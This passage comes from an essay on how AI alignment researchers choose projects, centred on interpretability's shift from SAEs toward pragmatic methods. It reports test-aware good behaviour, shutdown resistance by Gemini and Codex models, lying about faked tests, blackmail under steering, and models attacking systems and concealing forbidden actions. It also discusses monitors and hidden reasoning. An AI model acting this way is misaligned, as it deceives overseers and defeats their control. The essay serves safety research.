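The questions about feedback and leaving match Perez's experience. He warns that a project can take up a lot of time by making some progress without ever producing a clear result. He compares the project with the best alternative, because the answer to whether it is useful is usually yes. He finds it easier to stop when he is excited about something else.

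### How far to trust these accounts

People mostly ask successful researchers how they work, which can make a common method look better than it is. Suppose 100 researchers choose projects by running quick experiments and 10 percent succeed, while 10 researchers choose by thinking for a long time and 20 percent succeed. Someone who interviews all the successful researchers will find ten who used quick experiments and two who used long thought, even though long thought worked twice as often.

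Accounts of bad choices are much rarer. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe one they made when they were trainees working with Wentworth. They spent their first week choosing a project and settled on finding a general way to turn intuitive concepts into exact mathematical ones. They planned to begin with concepts such as roundness, or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile, and hoped the method would later work for agency and other ideas in alignment. They dropped the project, which had a clear route to impact but required them to solve a very general problem first.

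People also reconstruct their reasons afterwards. Perez can't remember what made him decide to have language models write his test questions. He remembers only a strong sense that the work should be easier. He also found it hard to say how much of his recent work had been top-down, because projects often switch between the two modes. So an interviewer's count of how many projects began with a theory of impact will be unreliable.

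Researchers can also be overconfident in their own plans. A workshop organiser asked three fairly young alignment researchers to plan complete solutions to levels of a puzzle game, *Baba Is You*, before making a move. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70 percent chance. Each tried three times, and all nine plans failed. If their estimates had been right and the attempts independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 40,000.

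This result favours Perez's habit of trying things early. But the organiser also found that the easiest parts of a puzzle to move were often distractions, and that working backward from the end was often faster. Puzzles are more deliberately misleading than research, but the players knew that a solution existed and found out at once when they were wrong, advantages that alignment researchers usually lack.

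Finally, each researcher's method suits the problems they chose. Perez limits his wider research advice, presented in a podcast episode from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2024), to highly experimental work on language models, and he says it does not cover interpretability. He can often test an idea in a day, and his colleagues at Anthropic point him to problems they think are important. Someone working alone on what it means for a mind to have values has no such experiment to run and may have nobody to ask, so copying Perez's method would probably lead her to work on a different problem.

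## Combining curiosity with a goal, a proxy task and a deadline

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a more general procedure in December 2025, in the post that explained why it had changed direction. The procedure is the most detailed written compromise between working backward and following curiosity. A project can begin either way, but the researcher has to show fairly soon that her finding makes a difference on an objective test.

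In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, team lead Neel Nanda said he wants insights that are both true and useful. Researchers fool themselves easily, so an objective test helps them find insights that are true. It helps them find useful ones only if the test has some connection to a goal that matters.

### From a theory of change to a proxy task

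The team calls a project *focused* if it starts from a theory of change. The researcher picks a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would bring a good outcome closer. A North Star usually concerns future models, so she can't measure progress toward it directly. She therefore chooses a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that should track progress toward the North Star. The table gives the team's examples.

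| Theory of change | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can tell how well aligned a future model is | Stop models acting differently when someone tests them | Suppress this behaviour in a present model that shows it |
| Developers catch a model that is scheming against them | Identify hidden goals in powerful systems | Give a model a known goal and see whether people who don't know the goal can find it |
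| Developers catch a model that is scheming against them | Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies that present models tell unprompted, for instance about having faked a test |
| Developers control what a model learns from extra training | Keep a model from learning a misleading cue that nobody can remove from the data | Train on data in which every example has the cue, and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

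Anthropic ran into the first of these problems when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, on one prompt about being in a test and another about talking to a real user. When the team subtracted the difference from the model's activations while it took the tests again, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

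Someone who wants to stop future models from acting differently when tested can learn from this which methods are likely to work, but she has to check that the method did what it appeared to do. The direction that Lindsey's team subtracted might also have contained something related to good behaviour. Subtracting it would then have made the model behave worse whether or not it thought it was being tested. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but says it is important to rule out.

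The last row of the table comes from a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. They kept the same theory of change and proxy task, but changed datasets and tried several methods that didn't work. They succeeded by removing the parts of the model's activations that represented the unwanted concepts. A focused project can therefore leave plenty of room for curiosity about how to reach the goal.

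The team advises researchers who have a proxy task to try the simplest methods first. In one of its own investigations, it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or let itself be switched off. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. The group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so this confusion doesn't explain every model's behaviour.

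### Whether success would change your mind

To test a proxy task, the team suggests that a researcher imagine succeeding at it. If success wouldn't make her believe she had made progress toward her North Star, she needs a different task. She can check this by asking how easily a useless method could also succeed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives a new lie detector a 10 percent chance of working on future models. A detector that would work has an 80 percent chance of passing her test, and one that wouldn't has a 20 percent chance. A pass should then raise her estimate from 10 to 31 percent. But suppose the test contains only lies that the model openly plans in its reasoning, with phrases like "I should lie now", and a detector that wouldn't work on future models passes 70 percent of the time. A pass should then raise her estimate only to 11 percent.

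Even the better proxies have weaknesses of this kind. In the test of finding hidden goals, researchers could search the model's training data, which included a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents. Some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not help with a model whose goal arose by accident. The DeepMind team still thinks the work produced real insights.

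A researcher can sometimes make a task more like the future problem by adding a condition. For example, people may not be able to judge a superhuman system's answers, so she could forbid herself to read the present model's answers and show them only to a weaker model. When the best available proxy is very poor, the team usually recommends waiting. For example, it considers deception by models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words an extremely important problem, but it knows too little about these future models to study the problem productively now.

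One commenter on the post would also allow a project with no proxy task if the researcher can explain why one is hard to find and why the work is worth continuing anyway. This exception matters to people working on the problems Benson-Tilsen considers central, because those problems are hard to test. The commenter acknowledged that such a case depends more on deductive reasoning, which is easier to get wrong and takes other researchers longer to check.

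### Exploring with a deadline

An *exploratory* project starts from curiosity, and the proxy task comes at the end. The team thinks curiosity is a powerful source of insights but has seen how easily people spend months on interesting questions that don't matter. It therefore asks researchers to start in a *robustly useful setting*, meaning a subject that seems worth studying from several points of view, not just under one theory of change. Such a setting often resembles future systems in some important way. The team admits this concept is fuzzy, but its examples include how reasoning models reach their answers, real cases of deception or cheating by models in use, and whether models have goals or beliefs. It prefers subjects that few people have explored.

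Toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 Small don't qualify. They are so artificial and so far from the most capable models that someone exploring them may only be studying quirks that other models don't share. The team thinks projects on them can be great, but expects those projects to have a convincing North Star and proxy task. By this standard, the researcher who noticed her small model's reasoning getting vaguer should be wary of exploring it out of curiosity alone. She could first check whether a large reasoning model shows the same effect.

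The team also excludes *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have an unwanted property. One commenter argued that these can resemble future systems more closely than ordinary present models do. For example, a researcher can put words such as "My secret plan is" at the start of a model's answer and let the model continue. This works well now partly because present models don't check for it. Future models may, and a researcher can imitate them by training a present model to do so. One of the post's writers replied that model organisms are acceptable for testing a specific prediction about future models, but doubted that exploring one freely would lead to useful discoveries. The commenter largely agreed about exploration but still thought that people developing new methods should use model organisms more.

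David Bau's defence of curiosity ended up fairly close to this advice about where to explore. Bau described how Galileo improved the telescope, showed Venice's senators ships fifty miles away, and then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long wrestled with the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and added more to the story about the dispute over whether the Earth moves round the Sun. But Bau would study what it means to think even if the answer had no practical use, whereas the DeepMind team wants its work to help with AGI.

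The researcher also sets a time limit in advance. The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction looks promising, but allows longer for slow work such as developing new model designs. During this period, she can ignore proxy tasks, though she should stop every few days to ask what the main idea is and whether she has found anything. When the time is up, she looks for a proxy task on which her insight makes a difference, preferably with help from someone outside the project. She may choose the task to fit what she found. If she can't find one, she can set one more fixed period, and after that she should move on. Elsewhere in the post, the team describes the limit more loosely, as a check after which she can continue if she still has ideas and consciously decides to.

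Her final test can be as simple as predicting the effect of a certain change, but the effect has to be in the model's behaviour. Suppose she thinks she has found the part of a model that represents being tested. A matching label from another interpretability tool is only weak evidence. She has better evidence if changing that part makes the model behave as though nobody were testing it.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also in MATS, explored what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, word by word, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider a step. When they supplied the "Wait", the base model could also reconsider fairly well. They guessed that it already had the skill but didn't use it at the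 right times. They checked this with a test they hadn't planned, in which the base model did the writing and the reasoning model only signaled when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team calls its accounts of these projects "stylised", and it chose to describe projects that worked. It doesn't report how many explorations it dropped after two weeks, or whether any of them later succeeded elsewhere.

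A deadline will sometimes end a good project, but it can still increase the number of discoveries a researcher makes. Suppose one exploration in five would lead to a discovery if she followed it for 12 weeks. If she follows each one to the end, she completes four in 48 weeks and can expect 0.8 discoveries. Now suppose that 60 percent of the good explorations show promise within two weeks, none of the others do, and she drops the rest at that point. An exploration then takes 3.2 weeks on average, so she can try 15 in the same 48 weeks and expect 1.8 discoveries, even though she abandons two of every five good explorations.

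With these numbers, the deadline is worth having if more than 20 percent of the good explorations show early signs. But this comparison assumes that she has 15 ideas worth trying and that quick and slow discoveries are equally valuable. If a slow discovery is worth more than about four quick ones, she would do better to follow every exploration to the end. Someone who shares Ngo's view of breakthroughs may well think slow discoveries are worth that much.

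### A version for newcomers

Exploration takes more research taste than focused work, so the team often recommends combining the two, especially to people early in their careers. A newcomer starts in a robustly useful setting, chooses a tentative proxy task, works on it for a few days, and decides whether to keep it. Someone who has explored several times without confirming anything interesting should consider focused projects for a while, because they teach skills that will help her explore later.

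The team worked this way with a large collection of transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. Anything the model learned at that stage ought to show up in them, but it wasn't clear how to use them. One tentative North Star was to discover strange behaviour in future models, and the proxy task was to find strange behaviour in this one. A second tentative one was to learn whether this kind of training causes models to recognise tests. The team found some signs that the model recognised tests, as well as outbursts of apparent frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". The team says the work was much less productive before it had a North Star.

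### Leaving the objective test until last

Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five members at the time, works with fewer limits. According to the DeepMind post, its members start with an interesting question or behaviour and try whatever they can think of until they understand what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

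The work on Sonnet 4.5 fits the pattern of a focused project, but it began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. When they did, the model blackmailed more often in tests. A more obvious proxy task would have been to stop the model from mentioning that it was in a test. But several ways of steering did that completely without producing the blackmail, so the researchers had to keep exploring to find out what was happening. They also had good reason not to aim directly for more blackmail, because they needed an unbiased measure of how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

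Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from the question "What is the Assistant?", the Assistant being the character that a chatbot plays. The team tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the Assistant. Only later did the team develop objective tests, such as whether holding the model to that direction makes it harder to manipulate without reducing its abilities. A two-week limit with one two-week extension might have ended the project before the team found anything.

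Google DeepMind's team thinks few of its readers can copy this approach. Lindsey's team is often among the first to study the inside of a new frontier model, and it can use private data such as training transcripts, so it has a good chance of finding something wherever it looks. It is also unusually good at choosing which leads to follow. The higher chance of a discovery weakens the case for a deadline. If four in five explorations would lead to a discovery, instead of one in five, the two-week limit is worth having only when at least half of those four show early signs.

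A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science of how models think. The update is about which questions the team chooses, and its members may still explore those questions as freely as before.

### Whether the metric displaces understanding

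Yogesh thinks researchers following the procedure try to track both how much they learned about a model and how much they improved a chosen measure. Because improvement on the measure is easier to see, it gradually becomes the only result that counts.

The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. People can't easily find a model's hidden goal without learning something about the model. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model deceives can look for the smallest change to the prompt that stops the deception. In earlier work, members of the team proposed that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, which implies that removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. When the aim is understanding, the team also cares less about whether another method would have scored higher.

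This answers only part of the complaint, because the team also thinks that most of interpretability's contributions to safety are better methods. Facts about present models are seldom useful in themselves because future models will be so different. Most projects will therefore still have to beat simpler methods to count as progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that a full understanding of how networks work is worth pursuing even when less ambitious research produces useful results sooner, partly because such an understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on.

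Yogesh's main example is a tool from Anthropic that turns a model's activations into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe the activations and another to reconstruct them from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the first model could describe things that aren't there. Yogesh concludes that the tool may fail in both ways.

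The evidence that the tool is useful is better than that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main case studies with independent methods, and AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Still, the tool seems to support Yogesh's distinction, because an investigator can use it to learn what a model is thinking about without learning how the model works.

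The other danger is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people aim at it. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the procedure but considers this its weakest point. The DeepMind team tells researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy task could differ from the North Star, and to change the task when it stops tracking the goal. Amer objects that the team doesn't fully explain how to tell when that has happened.

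The lie-detector example, where a useless detector had a 20 percent chance of passing, shows part of the problem. If the researcher tries ten useless versions and their results are independent, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will pass. She can guard against this by holding back a second test with different kinds of lies and using it once, on the version she has chosen. If the second test is as demanding as the first and independent of it, a useless version again has only a 20 percent chance of passing.

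She can't learn from the second test whether both tests leave out something that only future models will do. To judge that, she has to revisit her reasons for thinking today's lies resemble the ones she is worried about, and recheck them whenever a new model lies in a way neither test includes.

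## Interpretability as a case history, 2022 to 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote its procedure after spending much of 2024 on a method that worked less well than the team had hoped. The wider field makes a good case history because its researchers stated their theories of impact early, critics publicly attacked those theories, and two of the leading teams have since changed direction.

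Interpretability researchers originally aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps warn of problems in models not yet built.

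### Nineteen theories and a rebuttal

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) lists 19 arguments Nanda had heard for why interpretability would reduce existential risk. Nanda, then at Anthropic, wrote the list in one to three hours. A small discussion group scored the arguments. The top-ranked argument was that interpretability would speed up other alignment research by showing why a model gives misaligned answers. The next three were checking a model for deception, checking it more generally before release, and looking for evidence for or against the failures researchers feared. Predicting future systems came seventh, and helping rival developers trust one another came last. Nanda warned readers not to take these scores seriously.

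The group disagreed about when to use the tools. Nanda favoured examining a model after training. A model gets no feedback on how its internal reasoning looks, so even one skilled at deception might be unable to hide it. Others wanted to use the tools during training, to steer a model away from deception before it became good at it. Nanda feared that this would train the model to defeat the tools.

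A long list of theories protects a research area against surprises. If each of the 19 theories independently had a 10 percent chance of working out, the chance that at least one did would be 86 percent. But a list this long doesn't help much in choosing a project, because almost any study of a model's internals fits at least one theory on it.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023) rejects most of the list. The table gives four of the routes to impact Segerie discusses.

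| Route | Hope | Segerie's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Predict future systems | Mechanisms found in present models reveal laws that also hold for larger ones | Researchers usually explain a surprise after somebody else has found it by testing behaviour |
| Check for deception | Developers find signs of deception inside a model before they release it | The tools are far too weak |
| List every concept a model uses | People look through the list for dangerous ones | A concept is seldom dangerous alone, and a model that can recognise a gun may be harmless |
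| Reverse-engineer the whole model | People can read what the model does as they would read a program | A readable program as capable as GPT-4 would be dangerous, because people could easily improve it |

Segerie treated deception as the field's main motive and relied on Evan Hubinger's scale of eight levels of interpretability. Only the top two levels offer a way to deal with deceptive models, and Segerie thought the field had reached only level two. Even a good tool might find nothing, because a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when somebody examines it. Hubinger compares it to a robot that cleans factories and has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might do as it is told whenever an overseer is present, and form a different plan only when an opportunity arises.

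Segerie's broadest objection was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better with other methods. He expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a model, it would have done so with ordinary prompting. The DeepMind team's later study of shutdown resistance fits his view well, since they solved the problem by reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt.

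One participant in the discussion of Segerie's essay defended interpretability as the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works. Another answered that people who want such an understanding should pursue it directly, for example through mathematical theories of how very wide networks learn, rather than hope for it as a side effect. The second participant was reasoning backward from the goal, and assumed that somebody already knows the direct route to it.

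### Whether the reasons came after the choice

Segerie described giving a talk on interpretability, after which someone asked what the point of it was. He suspected that part of the field was exploring out of curiosity and hoping for a lucky find. He also thought people had studied induction heads, which help language models repeat earlier patterns, because they were easy to study.

Some evidence supports this suspicion. Nanda was already an interpretability researcher when he compiled his list, and he included the question of whether anyone needs a theory of impact for understanding systems that nobody understands. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023) describes a workshop exercise meant to help researchers, many of whom were already excited about the area, work out what they were aiming for and why. The evidence against the suspicion is that the 2021 paper stated a safety purpose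 before most of the field existed, but a passage in an introduction is weak evidence of its writers' motives.

A reason that a researcher finds late can still be a good one, but it is a poor guide if the researcher would carry on without it. The test is what the researcher does when the reason fails. Nanda has done fairly well on this test, because he later moved his team away from work he had championed. Looking back on the list, he wrote that he goes back and forth on how much to think about theories of impact from day to day. He would rather keep several in mind than work backward carefully from one fragile theory.

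### The sparse autoencoder episode

A single neuron in a network often seems to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network could store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts stored along these directions interfere little with one another as long as only a few are active at once.

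A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It turns each activation into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each entry that isn't. In the simplest version, training reduces

*(distance between the original and rebuilt activation)² + λ × (sum of the entries in the long list)*.

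The first term rewards accuracy, the second keeps most entries at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the passages that make an entry large and label that entry, for example as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

The DeepMind team hoped SAEs would give it a readable version of any activation, which would have made many other problems much easier. It spent months designing SAEs that rebuilt activations more accurately for a given number of active entries. In hindsight, the team thinks it learned little about its original question in the six months after Anthropic published an influential SAE paper in 2023. Perfect accuracy would have been very valuable, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error meant.

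The usual scores also made SAEs look better than they were. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a leading SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer of a language model, the model typically predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

Here is an invented example of how a score can hide this. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next word. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10 when a researcher sets one layer's activations to zero, and is 2.2 when the researcher replaces them with the SAE's version. The SAE has recovered 7.8 of the 8 points, or 97.5 percent. But on the scaling curves Bushnaq used, raising the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 is like training the model with at least 25 times less computing power. Bushnaq also noted that an SAE could miss half or even 90 percent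 of a model's concepts and raise the loss only slightly. Leo Gao agreed that the usual score was misleading and suggested also measuring how well people can explain when each entry becomes active. Nanda replied that nobody knew how to judge an SAE's quality.

A sensible label is also not enough to show that a method has found something the network learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of social emotion because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A researcher who finds a sensible label should therefore check whether the same procedure also finds one in an untrained network.

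The DeepMind team learned more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks. Contrary to the team's prediction, classifiers built from a few readable concepts mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge. Another group found that SAEs seemed better at spotting personal information, except on English-only data, where they did worse.

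SAEs did well when researchers did not know what to look for. Researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to help uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. This makes sense because someone who knows what she wants to detect can collect examples of it and train a probe, while an SAE may have no feature for it. If she doesn't know, she can still look through the SAE's features.

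DeepMind's team made SAEs a lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. The team doubts that it could have confidently concluded this from the accuracy scores. SAE research has continued elsewhere. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included a new SAE variant from researchers in the company's fellowship programme, who called SAEs a valuable tool.

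### A simple method that worked

The evaluation-awareness result on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the previous section, came from *steering*, a much simpler technique that adds or subtracts a direction in a model's activations while it runs. Jack Lindsey's team used steering in the audit before the model's release, so the finding that measured misalignment rose from 0 to about 8 percent was immediately useful.

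SAEs did not beat steering on this problem. The DeepMind team says it would certainly have predicted a year earlier that SAEs would help. It also cannot think of another method it would expect to outperform steering here. The obvious alternative is to write more realistic tests, but models can recognise text written by other models, which rules out most cheap ways of producing such tests.

This project would have been hard to choose in 2022. Researchers had long predicted that models would behave differently in tests, but saw almost no examples before 2025. Nanda's list included auditing, the general route, but he could not have specified the obstacle or the method that got around it.

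The result partly answers Segerie, because reading the model's answers had shown no misbehaviour. But Segerie doubted in 2023 that steering counted as interpretability, and the DeepMind team agrees that this use of steering does not. Lindsey's team used the model's internals to control its behaviour without needing to explain how the model recognised a test. So the case supports working with internals more clearly than it supports the original plan to understand them.

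Later work came closer to that plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool for turning activations into text during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents with the tool could also identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. This removes one weakness of the earlier hidden-goal test, in which investigators could search the training data for suspicious documents.

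### Why DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's team had two main reasons for the change of course it announced in December 2025. One was the field's record. The team saw real successes, but all had come from very incomplete understanding. It thinks networks have some orderly structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers had made little progress on the messy part. Larger SAEs picked up concepts that smaller ones had missed, so the remaining error was not just noise.

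The other reason was that AI had changed. Problems that had been hypothetical, such as deception and resistance to shutdown, had begun to appear in real models, where people could study them. The team also thought AGI might arrive fairly soon.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summed up Nanda's change of view as a move from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full understanding would remove 10 percentage points of risk and partial understanding 1 point. If their chances of success are 2 and 60 percent, the expected reduction is 0.2 points for full understanding and 0.6 for partial. If the chance of full understanding were 10 percent, its expected reduction would be 1 point, making it the better choice. Much of the case for changing course therefore depends on the chance of full understanding, which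 is small and hard to estimate.

The team also replaced its theories of impact. It now hopes to find out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or merely confused, to repair weak points in other safety methods, to build cheap monitors, and to influence what models learn in training. It chose these aims because they don't require a complete explanation of the model. An investigator can gather enough evidence about one suspicious action even if she could never prove that the whole model is safe. The first aim is close to the theory that Nanda's discussion group ranked highest in 2022, so the team had mostly lowered its estimate of how much understanding it needed.

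### Whether critics saw it coming

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, then called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He said he had left interpretability out of the 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* because he doubted it. He blamed one approach's years of dominance on a culture of genius worship around Christopher Olah, who helped found the field.

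Hendrycks took his position in advance, which is better than hindsight. Segerie's prediction was more specific. In 2023 he doubted that Anthropic's use of dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, would lead to safety, and he said that simpler methods would usually work better. They did on several of DeepMind's tests. A funder who had taken these warnings seriously could have asked for a comparison with ordinary probes before paying for a year of work on better SAEs.

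It is less clear that critics foresaw the whole outcome. Segerie thought interpretability had taught people nothing about deception and expected other methods to be better at finding it, but two years later steering revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. Someone who had left the field in 2023 on his advice would have avoided the detour but also missed that result. Judging how foreseeable the disappointment was would also require counting the sceptics' predictions about other research areas, including areas that later did well.

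### The case for continuing ambitious work

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers, including Gao, still work on reverse-engineering, compared with 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. The full understanding that Gao hopes for would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model might behave well because it is aligned or because it detects that it is being watched. Wiblin raised the related problem in the interview that even if researchers understood 90 percent of a model, the deception might be in the other 10 percent.

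In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire, who had worked with Olah on the early research, made a new argument for the ambitious side in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. The original example was a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that nothing reads it, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second example.

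On Cammarata's account, most neurons that seem to do several jobs began by detecting one idea and later came to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". The image model's neurons were hard to interpret mainly because of faults in the model's design. After Cammarata corrected these, without changing the model's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer, up from almost none. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of the units he examined had one main job, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

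Other researchers have doubts. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. A person can also know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce a plan.

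In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether plain neurons are useful for safety. Researchers should have tested SAEs this way earlier. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models.

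If Cammarata is right, SAEs were built to solve a problem that mostly didn't exist. The DeepMind team found in practical tests that SAEs performed worse than hoped, but couldn't tell from those tests why. Cammarata found his explanation by returning to the original evidence and spending many months looking at neurons one by one, open-ended work that a two-week limit might have stopped.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

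On 3 December 2026, a year after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey explained why Anthropic favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people may soon learn less by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that use activations directly. The team does not yet consider such monitors reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

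Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents need to know what the model was thinking when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment later.

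The team is continuing its basic science research on how models think and how they *generalise*, meaning how they apply what they learned in training to new situations. It studies thinking at several levels of abstraction, whereas its old programme tried to break a network into parts and describe how they interact. Generalisation matters for safety because developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet.

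These reasons weaken Segerie's claim that simpler methods will usually do better. The claim was fair while models reasoned in readable text and misbehaved openly. But a tool for reading activations becomes more valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative, even if the tool doesn't improve. This change was foreseeable by 2025, when Nanda called monitoring of written reasoning convenient but "very fragile". Few would have forecast it in 2022, before there were models that reasoned at length in words.

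### What to make of the detour

Several of the tools that safety teams now use came from curiosity-driven research. An early demonstration of steering came from a study of a small network that solved mazes, a setting so artificial that researchers following DeepMind's procedure would now avoid it when exploring. Attempts to understand how models store facts have also had a practical use. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda described a method for editing facts that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The method seems to have added strong new records without deleting the old one, so that a mention of the tower could lead the model to say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. Shone and Dunlap found something similar in models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, where most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who releases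 a model for anyone to modify needs to know whether such knowledge is gone or only hidden.

The SAE researchers' theory of impact was that SAEs would make activations readable, which would let people find dangerous concepts, detect deception and correct models more precisely. But for a long time they mostly measured the first step, using a score that didn't show whether activations had become readable. A team that followed Carol Weiss's advice to collect data at every step would have compared an SAE with a probe on some practical task within the first few months. Both methods already existed, though the team would still have had to choose a fair task.

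Nobody can say what the same researchers would have achieved if they had planned more strictly or followed their curiosity more freely. They might have developed steering sooner, or they might have left for other work and never built the skills that Anthropic's auditors used. The teams with the best results also had early access to the most capable models, which would have helped them however they chose their projects.

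One success is also weak evidence about a general policy. Suppose someone is unsure whether 30 or 60 percent of curiosity-led research areas eventually produce something useful, and thinks the two equally likely. After learning that interpretability produced something useful, she should raise the probability of the higher figure only from 50 to 67 percent. She should raise it even less if she heard about interpretability because it succeeded.

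Anthropic's new plan will be easier to judge than the 2022 list because it has a time limit. By June 2028, 18 months after the update, outsiders will be able to check how many incidents its activation monitors caught that a reader of the model's outputs missed, if Anthropic publishes the failures too.

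## Evidence from science funding on directed and undirected research

Interpretability is a single field, but governments and foundations have funded enough research in medicine and engineering to compare thousands of projects. Most comparisons are between *directed* research, which a funder supports for a particular use, and *undirected* research, which scientists do to understand something. This distinction is close to the one between backchaining and forward-chaining, but a scientist with a directed grant may still follow curiosity from day to day, and one with an undirected grant may have a use in mind.

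### Two government reports that disagreed

In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense wanted to know what it had gained from the roughly $10 billion it had spent on science and technology since the Second World War. Teams of specialists examined 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, and looked for technology in each that an earlier system for the same job had lacked. They traced each new piece of technology back to the points where somebody had an idea and tested it, which they called *events*.

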